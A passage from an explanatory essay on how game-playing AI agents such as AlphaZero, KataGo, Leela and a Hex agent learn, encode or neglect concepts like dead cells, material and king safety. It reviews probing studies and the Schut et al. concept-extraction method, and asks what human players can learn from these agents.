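The same study also found behaviour that looks more like indifference. The solver can measure how much a move improves its own part of the board, which mathematicians call the move's incentive. If one move has a higher incentive than all the others, a player can safely choose it without working out the rest of the game. Other moves may also win, but only because of the position on the rest of the board. In a set of 345 positions with a single best incentive, KataGo with a small search always chose a winning move, but it chose the one with the best incentive in only 74 per cent of them.

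Husna and Müller suggested that KataGo concentrates on finding any win and does not learn small differences between moves. But they also found signs of ignorance in some simple endgames, where the network had not learned the correct relative values of similar moves and often preferred a capture worth slightly less. They said their experiments were not detailed enough to fully explain why KataGo struggles to find the best of such moves.

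Opponents can exploit other gaps in KataGo's knowledge. Husna and Müller cite Wang and colleagues, who trained programs that targeted its weaknesses and beat it in more than 97 per cent of games, even when KataGo used some search. One attack Müller described in the talk works because KataGo fails to recognize when a group of stones is being surrounded.

These results apply to particular versions. The chess study used a network from 2021, when Leela's developers already had stronger ones for tournaments, and the Go study used KataGo version 1.12.4. Newer networks may well solve some of the positions these versions got wrong.

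### Ladders in ELF OpenGo

Most of these errors come from endgames or composed puzzles, but ladders occur in ordinary Go. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones, and the other extends the group to escape. The chase zigzags across the board until the group reaches either the edge, where it is captured, or a stone of its own color that saves it. The outcome can therefore depend on a single stone far from where the chase begins.

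People find ladders fairly easy to read because each move forces the next, so a beginner can trace the path diagonally across the board. A tree search has to follow the same path, possibly for dozens of moves, unless the network has learned to recognise how the ladder will end.

Tian and colleagues built ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, and reported in 2019 that it had only partially mastered ladders. Lovering and colleagues cite it as an exceptionally strong program that had not fully learned a basic concept. Indifference is a less likely explanation here than for dead cells, because a player who misreads a ladder can lose a large group of stones. But a program that is far enough ahead can lose a group and still win, so we would need to check whether a particular mistake changed the result.

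### How to tell indifference from ignorance

If a move turns a win into a draw or a loss, the agent either hadn't learned the right move or didn't search enough to find it. More search can help distinguish these cases. Leela corrected its king move after 12,000 simulations, whereas KataGo did not find the only winning move in one puzzle with any search Husna and Müller tried.

A wasted move that leaves the result unchanged may come from indifference. But an agent that could not recognise a dead cell would also fill one in a won game, so the dead-cell failures in Hex could have either cause.

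The values an agent assigns to moves can suggest whether it doesn't care or doesn't know. Husna and Müller propose measuring these values separately for winning and losing moves, since the value of a winning move should approach a 100 per cent chance of winning and that of a losing move should approach zero. An agent that gives similar values to moves that all win may be indifferent between them, but one that gives similar values to winning and losing moves doesn't understand the position.

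A more direct test is to change the position so that the wasted move would matter. In Go, a researcher could adjust komi, the points that White receives for moving second, until the leader has no points to spare. The player who started the forum thread proposed something similar to improve AlphaGo. Extra value networks, trained with a less favourable komi, would be used to choose between moves that all seemed certain to win. In Hex, a researcher could build positions where Black must act immediately to win and one empty cell is dead. If the agent fills dead cells in won games but reliably avoids them in these positions, indifference is the better explanation. If it still fills them and loses, it has failed to recognise either that the cell is dead or that it must act immediately.

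## Do human chess concepts fade inside strong chess networks?

Probes can detect most of the human concepts that researchers have looked for in AlphaZero's chess network once the program is strong. A few fade as training continues, and in a network trained a different way, concepts become much harder to detect in the deeper layers. But how well a probe detects a concept may not reflect how much that concept affects the network's moves, even when the probe detects it almost perfectly or not at all.

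### What probes found in AlphaZero

The first detailed evidence came from McGrath and colleagues, who followed AlphaZero's network through a million training steps. In each of several copies saved along the way, they trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers. They typically trained a probe on 100,000 positions from human games, then tested how well it predicted the concept in 30,000 new ones. Some concepts were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a player can capture the opposing queen. Others were scores from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written formulas for king safety, threats and other features of a position.

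Many of these concepts were hard to read from the board or from the untrained network. Accuracy often stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy usually rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network had finished computing these concepts by that depth, and that the later layers were choosing a move or computing something not on the researchers' list.

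This counts against the idea that AlphaZero encodes human concepts poorly in general. Nothing in its training had rewarded it for resembling human thought.

To estimate how much each concept influences AlphaZero's evaluation, the researchers fitted a simple formula that imitates the network's value:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is a concept's score in a position, each w is that concept's weight, and b is a constant. The tanh function converts any number to one between −1 and 1, the same range as AlphaZero's value. The fit sets the weights to bring v̂ as close as possible to the network's value across 100,000 positions.

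In one version, the concepts were the differences between the two players' counts of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If a pawn had a weight of 0.1 and a knight 0.3, a knight would count as three pawns in the formula. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to the values beginners learn, which are about three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

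Another version used six of Stockfish's scores, rescaled to make their weights comparable. Material and space (room to manoeuvre) gained weight within 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility had little weight until about step 32,000.

### Three exceptions

Stockfish's threats score became easier to read from AlphaZero's network during training, then harder again as AlphaZero grew stronger. Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the network's later layers after 100,000 training steps.

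The third exception, imbalance, is a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, especially a pair of bishops. A probe could read it from the early layers but not from the last layer before the network splits to produce its policy and value. Its weight in the evaluation rose slightly at about 32,000 steps and soon fell back to roughly zero.

The network therefore seems to neglect imbalance in both senses, since it stops encoding the concept and the concept has almost no influence on the evaluation. But a weight near zero doesn't prove neglect, because weight can be split among overlapping concepts. Two bishops often have many squares to move to, so some of their value could be counted in the weight on mobility.

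Material is a different case because it still predicted AlphaZero's value well. AlphaZero computes that value entirely from the last shared layer, so anything that affects the value must reach that layer in some form. The most likely explanation is that the later layers had blended material with other information about the position.

### A network where concepts fade with depth

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reported a much broader decline. They studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. It plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed it for six concepts:

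- control of the centre
- knight outposts, which are secure advanced squares for a knight
- open files and diagonals
- pawn play in the centre
- pawn advances on the queen's side
- pawn advances on the king's side

The probes had to separate positions that contained a concept from positions that did not, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In the early layers, they reached accuracies of up to 85 per cent. By layer 15, most had fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, and the probes could barely detect some of the concepts.

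The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that makes memorised openings useless by shuffling the pieces on each player's back row. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions. The best probe for knight outposts, for example, fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent accuracy. Lomasov and colleagues described the overall drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but their published results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

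The researchers took the probes' drop in performance on Chess960 as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns and doesn't understand the concepts in the abstract. The test can't establish this, because the probes, like the network, had been trained only on ordinary chess, so the probes could be what failed to generalise. Probes trained only on Chess960 did even worse for several concepts. The researchers suggested that the network is less able to interpret these positions, but those probes were also trained on at most 40 examples of each concept.

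The decline with depth is harder to dismiss, but it comes from a network that did not learn by self-play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that the network's makers trained it to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish, another chess program. The decline therefore can't show that playing to win makes a network lose human concepts.

The most accurate type of probe also read only a small part of the network's internal state. A transformer splits its input into tokens, in this case 79, and keeps a separate list of 1,024 numbers for each. This probe read only the token that the network uses to rate its chosen move, so it would miss any information about the centre that the deeper layers kept in the tokens for the central squares. Another type read all the tokens and also showed a decline, but it was weak throughout, with accuracies of 57 to 67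 per cent on ordinary chess, perhaps because it had about 81,000 numbers per position and few positions to learn from.

### Does a readable concept matter more?

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) tested whether a probe's accuracy reflects how much a network relies on a concept. They used Stockfish, which now evaluates positions with a small neural network. They retrained that network six times, each time leaving out every training position that contained a particular concept. Each handicapped version then played 9,000 games against the normal one. They measured a concept's importance by the loss in Elo points, the standard unit of chess strength.

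| Concept left out of training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

A loss of 31.6 points means scoring about 45.5 per cent against the normal version. The researchers also invented a deliberately irrelevant concept, five pawns on dark squares, and its effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

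They then probed the normal network for the same concepts with three types of probe. The correlation between probe accuracy and the concepts' importance was between 0.68 and 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. The probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although losing the first weakened the program twice as much. Six concepts are also too few for a precise estimate. By the usual calculation, a correlation of 0.7 from six points has a 95 per cent interval of about −0.26 to 0.96.

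A better measure was the difference between a probe's accuracy on the normal network and its accuracy on the network that had never seen the concept. This difference had a correlation with importance of up to 0.92, but measuring it requires retraining the whole network for every concept, which is rarely practical for a large network.

So the weaker probe results for dead cells in Hex say little about how much weight the agent gave them.

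### What a fading probe can mean

When a concept becomes harder to read, there are at least four possible explanations:

- The network has dropped the concept.
- The network has merged the concept into another one, or replaced it with a better version.
- The network still stores the concept, but in a form or place that the probe can't read.
- The network has already used the concept and no longer needs to keep it.

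Only the first would leave nothing for a learner to recover.

King safety in Stockfish is a good example of replacement. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared Stockfish's network with the older formula its programmers wrote by hand. They calculated a Shapley value for each concept, the average improvement in predicting an evaluation when that concept is added to each possible combination of the others. King safety scored 0.086 for the old formula and 0.019 for the network. Threats fell from 0.012 to 0.004, and imbalance from 0.076 to 0.040.

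The network gave little weight to the programmers' version of king safety because it had found a better one, though these figures alone suggest that it neglects king safety. The researchers examined positions where the network and the old formula disagreed about which side was clearly better. The formula often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king at once, and the network judged such attacks more realistically. The network could also recognise forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and other threats that the old program needed search to find.

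Something similar may have happened to threats in AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues found that a probe for whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move kept improving through the layers. They also examined the largest errors of a probe for Stockfish's total score. In all 12 of these cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could recapture Black's queen in an exchange. They suggested that AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead, while Stockfish does this in its search rather than in its scoring formula. The probe's errors may therefore have occurred because AlphaZero's network took more into account than Stockfish's formula did.

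The way a network stores a concept can also make a probe's results misleading. In a 2024 study, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a description of the board from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild it. As training went on, a linear probe became worse at telling from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen. Yet the network could rebuild the board almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers must still have held that information. A more complex probe, a small neural network, detected it more reliably.

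The choice of tool mattered even more in *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a language model that reasons about chess. One tool for reading the model's internal activity identified the piece the model was about to mention about 94 per cent of the time, while a simpler tool applied to the same layer almost never did.

### Looking inside without choosing the concepts first

A probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for. In newer studies, researchers break a network's activity into thousands of separate features and work out what activates each one. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chessformer* for Maia-3, a transformer trained to predict human moves. They found features for forks and for pins, where a piece can't safely move because it shields a more valuable one. These features were most active on the squares involved. The researchers could make sense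 of other features only after seeing which squares activated them, so a method that treats the board as a whole could miss them.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to Leela Chess Zero, whose training follows AlphaZero's. Through the layers, the features that affected the choice of move became concentrated on two squares, the one the piece would leave and the one it would reach. By the last layer, these squares accounted for nearly all the effect. This matches the design of the network, which scores each move from its start and end squares.

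A broad concept such as control of the centre could therefore shape the choice of move and then become hard to read. This plausibly explains the decline that Lomasov and colleagues observed, since their best probe read the token for the move. But the evidence comes from a different network with different training, and nobody appears to have tested this explanation on their network.

Some human ideas remain near the output. In one of Leela's last layers, Lin and colleagues found a feature that marks squares where the player's queen or rook can attack the enemy king. When the feature was active, the rule they wrote for it was correct 64.5 per cent of the time. They also found features that matched no concept they had defined in advance, and some that they could not interpret.

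The layers that matter for a concept can also shift with the skill level a network imitates. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so a researcher can make it imitate stronger or weaker players without retraining it. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) disabled each of the network's 128 attention heads, which pass information between squares, and measured the effect on a given move. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 increased the average depth of the heads that mattered for knight forks by 0.88 of a layer, in a network with eight layers. For forks by other pieces, the shift was a little over half a layer. A researcher who probes only one layer could mistake such a shift for the loss of the concept.

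### Knowing a concept without using it

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a network can encode concepts and fail to act on them. It studies Maia-2, an earlier network that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. The study draws on over a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones, to test whether the weaker settings had lost any knowledge.

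Probing showed no sign that human chess concepts had faded. The probes' accuracy averaged about 96 per cent across 172 concepts, and for a typical concept it varied by only 0.57 percentage points between settings. But the network chose the best move in 14.4 per cent of the positions at ratings below 1200, and in 89.4 per cent at ratings from 1800 to 1999.

The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into move probabilities, making a separate version for each concept. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent on positions not used in the retraining. In another test, they amplified features linked to the relevant concepts, and the share rose to 42.7 per cent. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3 per cent.

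The information needed for the better moves was therefore available even when the network blundered. The original final layer did not necessarily cause the blunders, since the rating affects the earlier layers too. Maia-2 is also trained to reproduce human mistakes, which is an obvious explanation for why it doesn't use what it encodes, but this explanation doesn't apply to AlphaZero.

Leela, which is closer to AlphaZero, has a similar gap. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles where the move from an intermediate layer was correct but the final output was a different move. In 97 per cent of these, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

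Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. The researchers measured how the moves favoured at each layer would change Stockfish's scores for king safety and threats. The moves favoured at later layers did more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to put less emphasis on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. So, at least for these puzzles, two familiar human concepts had too much influence near the network's output.

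Indifference doesn't explain these failures. When the researchers ran the search that Leela uses to produce its training data, the correct moves received an average of 93.1 per cent of the visits. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network the solutions, but it had probably never seen them. The full program also finds the solutions with enough search.

Jiao and colleagues' method could also help explain the dead-cell failures in Hex. A researcher could retrain only the Hex agent's final policy layer to avoid dead cells, then test the agent on new positions. If it stopped filling dead cells, its earlier layers must already have encoded enough information to recognise them. If it still filled them, the information might be missing, or stored in a form that the final layer can't use.

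## Why would people need a concept that the agent can do without?

A concept is useful if it saves effort or prevents mistakes, so its value depends on who uses it. The Hex agent wins most of its games even though it sometimes fills dead cells, which suggests that it would gain little from avoiding them. A person, who calculates more slowly and makes more mistakes, could gain much more.

### How people's games differ from AlphaZero's

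In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of their 2025 paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues compared AlphaZero's moves with those of four chess grandmasters. They suggested that the moves differ partly because of differences in objectives, time and computation.

AlphaZero learned by playing itself, so it plays as if its opponent has the same knowledge and will reply with the best move. People play opponents who make mistakes. In a drawn position, a grandmaster may choose a move that complicates the game, hoping the opponent will go wrong, even if the move is slightly worse against perfect play. AlphaZero looks for the best plan regardless of how complicated the position becomes.

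People also have limited time and energy, and a serious chess game can take hours. When they are ahead, they often simplify the position to win quickly and with less risk, whereas AlphaZero gains nothing from speed and sometimes chooses a slow win. AlphaZero can also defend complicated positions that need a lot of calculation, while a person may prefer a "safer" move, one that leaves less chance of a later mistake.

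Schut and colleagues offer these explanations as conjectures based on a small number of puzzles. They did not test them, for example by giving AlphaZero less computing time or rewarding it for faster wins. But the limits on human players are real, and some of their consequences are easy to work out.

### What ignoring dead cells saves

Suppose a Hex position has 12 empty cells and 3 of them are dead. The players could fill the 12 cells in 12! (about 479 million) orders. If they ignore the dead cells, only 9! (362,880) orders remain, which is fewer by a factor of 1,320.

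Ignoring the dead cells is safe. *Playing and Solving the Game of Hex* (Henderson, 2010) explains that a player who has a winning strategy always has one that never uses a dead cell. An opponent who fills one has in effect passed.

The factor of 1,320 exaggerates the saving, though, because many orders of play lead to the same position. If the players take turns and we ignore that some games end early, the 12 cells allow 143,365 positions and the 9 live cells allow 6,046. A program that recognises repeated positions would therefore save a factor of about 24. A person would never go through all these positions, but would still have three fewer moves and three fewer replies to consider at each turn.

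The Hex agent has less to gain from the concept of a dead cell because it doesn't work through every order of moves either. If the game is still open, filling a dead cell gives the opponent a free move. The value estimates should then fall, and the search will turn to other moves without the agent having to identify the cell as dead.

### Dead cells in programs that solve Hex

No known study has measured how much learning about dead cells improves people's Hex play. The best evidence that the concept saves work comes from solvers, programs that prove who wins with perfect play. A solver has to show that a move works against every reply, including the pointless ones, rather than just pick a promising move.

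In 1981 the mathematician Claude Berge asked which properties of Hex might help to solve puzzles. Björnsson, Hayward and colleagues (2007) responded with a study of dead cells, *Dead Cell Analysis in Hex and the Shannon Game*. They proved that recognising dead cells is NP-complete in the Shannon game, which generalises Hex to any network of points, so no known method is fast in every case. They also showed how to recognise some ignorable cells from the local pattern alone. A solver, like a person, therefore relies on the cases that are easy to spot.

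In *Solving 7×7 Hex*, Hayward, Björnsson and colleagues (2004) used a simple pattern of captured cells in the first program to solve the seven-by-seven board. If a player has a piece one row from their own edge, and the two edge cells it touches are empty, the player can always connect it to the edge, as with a bridge. The program could therefore fill in both cells for that player without changing who wins.

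Filling in captured cells made it easier to find threats, and each threat ruled out the moves that didn't interfere with it. In one example, White had a single piece on the board and Black had 48 empty cells to choose from. After filling in two captured cells, the program found two ways for White to win if White could move again. Black had to interfere with both, which left 13 cells to consider.

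According to Henderson, filling in these captured edge cells made solving all the opening moves on this board ten times faster. In *Solving 8x8 Hex*, Henderson, Arneson and Hayward (2009) solved every opening on the eight-by-eight board in just under 301 hours. Their program used 273 patterns to find cells it could fill in or ignore, including 5 for dead cells and 12 for captured cells. Filling in one group of cells could reveal another, so the program repeated the process until it found no more.

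The larger set of patterns helped much less than the first one had. When Henderson and colleagues removed it from their full program, the program took 12 per cent longer to solve the seven-by-seven openings. Adding it to a basic version without their other improvements made that version 33 per cent slower. These tests used different versions of the solver from the one that became ten times faster, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a few common patterns provide most of the benefit, which would help people because they would struggle to memorise all 273.

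Programs that only have to play well gain less from such concepts. Henderson tested this with an early version of MoHex, which used tree search but had no neural network. It judged positions by filling the rest of the board almost at random many times and counting how often each side won. Adding knowledge of safe connections and of cells to avoid to the search tree helped about as much as doubling the number of these random games. Doubling them was worth roughly 36 Elo points, or a score of about 55 per cent against the version without the doubling.

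When Henderson used patterns in MoHex's random games to identify cells to avoid, the program became no stronger and sometimes weaker. One plausible reason is that checking for patterns takes time, while the moves wasted without them tend to cancel out because both sides waste moves in a random game. The same correct knowledge was valuable in another part of the program.

People have to choose moves under time pressure, as a playing program does, but they also have to convince themselves that a connection can't be broken, which is a small proof. Reusable patterns can help them with much larger proofs. According to Henderson, Jing Yang solved the seven-by-seven board by hand in 2001, two years before a program did, using more than 40 templates and 12 pages of case analysis. Yang's templates described connections rather than dead cells, but they saved work in a similar way, by letting one argument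 cover many positions.

### Counting points in Go and simplifying in chess

Late in a game of Go, players count points to find out who is ahead and how much each remaining move is worth. Suppose Black is ahead by 1.5 points and twice chooses a move worth one point less than the best one. If White makes no mistakes, Black loses by half a point.

The count also helps a player decide how much risk to take. A player ten points ahead can give up two points to remove a threat, but a player 1.5 points ahead cannot. AlphaGo makes this decision using its estimate of who will win, so it doesn't need the score. A person has no such estimate and has to count.

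AlphaGo's games are poor material for learning this skill, because a student who sees only the moves and a half-point win can't tell whether the game was close throughout or AlphaGo had a larger lead and gave up points.

In chess, a player who is winning often simplifies by exchanging pieces, so that there is less to calculate and less that can go wrong. AlphaZero has much less need to do this. Suppose a person makes a mistake that throws away the win on one move in every 100, while a program does so on one in every 10,000. Their chances of completing a win depend on how many moves it takes:

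| Remaining moves | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 99.8% |
| 60 | 55% | 99.4% |

Choosing the slow win lowers the person's chance of winning by 27 percentage points and the program's by less than half a point. The error rates behind these figures are invented, and real mistakes are more likely in some positions than in others.

The person also shouldn't always choose the shortest win. If simplifying the position lengthens the win to 40 moves but cuts the error rate to one in 500 moves, the chance of success is 92 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the 20-move win. The person therefore needs a sense of which positions are easy to play, but a program that rarely makes mistakes has little need for one.

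### When the agent is right to drop a concept

Sometimes people should give the concept less weight, as the agent does. Lovering and colleagues, citing the program's developers, report that AlphaGo Zero learned some joseki, the standard corner sequences in Go, used them for part of its training, and then abandoned them. They presume that it had found more effective moves. If so, tradition alone would be a poor reason for players to keep using the old sequences.

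A program's decision to stop playing a sequence does not prove that the sequence is bad. AlphaGo Zero could have dropped some sequences that were just as good as the ones it kept, because the search tends to follow the policy when moves are about equally good. Comparing the results of games that begin with each sequence would help show whether the dropped ones are worse.

Chess players learn three "golden rules" for the opening: control the centre, develop the pieces and bring the king to safety. Schut and colleagues think these rules can bias people towards moves that fit them, while AlphaZero adapts its priorities to the position. As examples, they point to its lower emphasis on material and its preference for space and active pieces.

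In one of their examples, White attacks with a bishop and provokes Black into moving a pawn in front of the king, then retreats the bishop. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This goes against a basic principle of chess, but White ends up better because the pawn move has weakened the Black king's position. If White moves the bishop directly to the square it retreats to, Black never moves the pawn, and the same sacrifice loses.

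The usual rule about queens is therefore wrong in one position and right in another that differs by a single pawn move. AlphaZero's sacrifice doesn't show that material doesn't matter, since the piece values that McGrath and colleagues recovered from its evaluations were close to the ones beginners learn. But those values compare the pieces with one another, so AlphaZero could still give material as a whole less weight against other advantages than people do.

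A rule can be worth following even if it has exceptions. A club player with two minutes left will probably do better to keep the queen, although a grandmaster with an hour left may have time to check whether sacrificing it works.

### Three reasons for neglect

An agent might neglect a concept because the concept does not affect the result, because search does the same job, or because the concept is a poor guide. A learner should respond differently in each case.

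If the concept does not affect the result, the learner should keep it and study it somewhere else. Examples are dead cells in a won game of Hex and the difference between a quick win and a slow one. The agent's moves in these positions are almost no evidence of the concept's value to people. If the agent acts on the concept once the winning side would lose by wasting a move, it was able to do so all along and had nothing to gain from it in the original position.

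If the agent's search does the same job as the concept, the learner should keep the concept as a shortcut and use the agent to check the answers it leads to. A person can't copy the search and may struggle to follow up correctly on a move that depends on it. To test whether search is replacing the concept, researchers can give the agent less search and see whether it starts making the mistakes that the concept would prevent. For example, Leela's network made far more mistakes in chess endings without search, although Haque and colleagues did not sort those mistakes by concept. If the agent avoids the mistakes even without search, its network has probably learned the concept or something that works as well.

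If the concept is a poor guide, the learner should find out where it fails and then narrow, replace or drop it. In chess endings and on small Hex boards, a tablebase or solver can show whether following the concept leads to losing moves. Elsewhere, researchers can take positions where following the concept would lead to a different move from the agent's, and have strong programs play many games from each move. If the concept's moves consistently do worse, the agent is right not to play them.

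That would still not show which move is better for a particular learner. To find that out, the games should be between players of the learner's strength, or between programs such as Maia that imitate them. A sacrifice might win for AlphaZero and lose for most club players because they misplay the positions that follow. Those players could reasonably keep using the ordinary rule until they have learned to play those positions.

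More than one reason can apply to the same concept. While a Hex game is undecided, search may steer the agent away from dead cells, and once the game is won, those cells no longer matter. But dead cells can't be a poor guide, because a winning player provably never needs them. There is no such proof for material. AlphaZero's sacrifices may work because piece values are misleading in those positions, because its search can handle the complications, or both. A person with little time to calculate should expect to benefit from copying them only in the first case.

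## Do concepts extracted from AlphaZero carry its priorities to the people taught them?

Concepts extracted from AlphaZero probably carry its priorities to the people taught them, at least in what the concepts leave out, though nobody has tested this directly. The main method for extracting new concepts looks for differences between the lines of play AlphaZero prefers and those it rejects. Where AlphaZero has no preference, the method has no differences to find, so it is likely to miss ideas that matter only to people. Schut and colleagues, who developed the method, taught some of the resulting concepts to four chess grandmasters. All four then chose AlphaZero's moves more often, but the trial did not measure whether they played better chess.

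### How the method finds a concept

Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, because they expected these to be complex and possibly new to people. They compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger should score about 61 per cent against the weaker. They then kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions' policies favoured different moves.

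From each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line, which is a sequence of moves for both players, and many lines that it rates lower. Each position along a line also produces activity in the network. At any one layer, this activity is a long list of numbers. The method looks for a simple, consistent difference between the lists for the preferred line and the lists for a worse one:

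minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

Here zₜ⁺ is the network's activity after t moves of the preferred line, zₜ⁻ is the same for the worse line, and T is the length of the lines. The vector v represents the concept and has one weight for each number in z. The product v · z is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its weight, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. Keeping ‖v‖₁ small pushes most weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the network's numbers.

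Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the preferred line and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 in the worse one. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the formula as printed, so this example also requires the preferred line to score at least 1 point more. A weight of 2 on the first number is enough, since 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.4 = 1. Using only the third number would take a weight of −10. The method picks the first number because its weight is closer to zero, and the concept is whatever that number responds to.

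A real layer can have 16,384 numbers, and many different vectors could separate one pair of lines. To narrow them down, the researchers added worse lines that branch off from the preferred line a move or more later. The vector then has to separate the preferred line from all of them.

A preferred line can also be better because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece. In that case the inequality is reversed, and the vector represents something that AlphaZero avoids. AlphaZero may also have chosen between the lines arbitrarily, because they contain the same concepts to the same degree and lead to about equally good positions. This third possibility matters most for neglected concepts. Schut and colleagues deal with it by ignoring pairs of lines with similar values and similar visit counts in the search.

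To decide which layers to examine, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions in which its activity varied. In layer 19, the last layer before the network splits, they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. One of the policy layers showed a similar gap. The positions were slightly less varied in AlphaZero's games, so the extra directions seem to come from how the network processes them. The researchers took these gaps as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack, and they searched for concepts in these two layers. This is only a rough sign, because a network's activity can vary more without the network holding more useful knowledge.

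### Two filters

Many of the resulting vectors represent known ideas or apply to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether a weaker copy of AlphaZero could learn them.

For each concept, the researchers collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. To find a student that did not yet know the concept, they searched the copies of the network saved during training and chose the latest one that agreed with the final AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes, adjusting its move probabilities towards the final AlphaZero's, and tested it on the rest.

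Control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Students trained on prototypes also got better at random positions, so part of what they learned was not specific to the concept.

This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the 20 per cent limit on the student's initial agreement, so the filter selects for ideas that AlphaZero learns late as well as ideas it can teach.

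The other filter tests for novelty. The researchers found the main directions of network activity in AlphaZero's games and, separately, in human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

If the error is 0.30 with the human directions and 0.22 with AlphaZero's, the novelty score is 0.08. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

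### Where AlphaZero's priorities enter

The extraction method uses AlphaZero's value estimates and search visit counts to decide which of two lines is better. Suppose White has a won position where one line gives checkmate in 8 moves and another in 40, and AlphaZero values both at 0.99. If the search also visits them about equally often, the method discards the pair. That is correct for explaining AlphaZero's choice, because AlphaZero doesn't favor either line. But a person would have a good reason to prefer the quicker win, and discarding the pair removes whatever idea leads to it from the data.

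This indifference also explains many wasted moves, so the rule that keeps arbitrary choices out of the method also removes examples that could teach someone to finish a won game efficiently. This conclusion follows from how Schut and colleagues select their pairs, though they don't draw it.

The rule could let some arbitrary choices through. When two moves are equally good, one can still receive most of the visits because the policy gives it a higher probability. If the rule keeps such a pair because the visit counts differ, the method will look for a concept to explain an arbitrary preference. The filters might not remove that concept, since a student can copy a consistent habit as easily as a useful idea. In the worst case, the extracted concept would favour the slower win.

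The novelty filter is more obviously biased against neglected concepts. A concept that people use often and AlphaZero rarely uses should be more typical of human games, and so should get a low score. If AlphaZero's network doesn't encode a concept at all, the method can't find it even in human games, because the researchers use the same network to represent those games. Removing human knowledge suited the researchers' aim, which was to find knowledge that only machines have.

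The tests also use AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers, both for the student network and for the grandmasters. The selection guarantees that AlphaZero's line is better than the lines it is compared with, but another move may be just as good. A grandmaster who found a simpler way to keep the same advantage would get no credit.

### How strong is this inference?

A concept that makes no difference in a won game may decide a close one, which limits what the method would miss. In a close game, lines that follow the concept end with different values from lines that ignore it, so the method keeps the pair and can learn from it. The method is most likely to miss ideas that almost never change the result for AlphaZero, such as how to win quickly or how to keep a won position simple.

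The loss would also be small for the people in this trial, because grandmasters already know how to win from a winning position. It would matter more to someone who learned chess only from extracted concepts.

The mathematics also doesn't require AlphaZero to rank the lines. Schut and colleagues tested their method on known concepts, using human labels to set up the constraints, and found that it could recover the concepts from few examples. A researcher could do something similar for speed by taking pairs of winning lines from a chess tablebase and labelling the faster one as better. If the network encodes anything that distinguishes quick wins from slow ones, the method should be able to find it. If it finds nothing, either the network doesn't encode the distinction or a simple weighted sum can't represent it.

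The Hex agent would allow a more direct test, because Lovering and colleagues have already shown which concepts it neglects. Someone could run the whole method on that agent and check whether any of the surviving concepts picks out dead cells. No known study has done this, so the argument still relies on the design of the method.

### What the grandmasters learned

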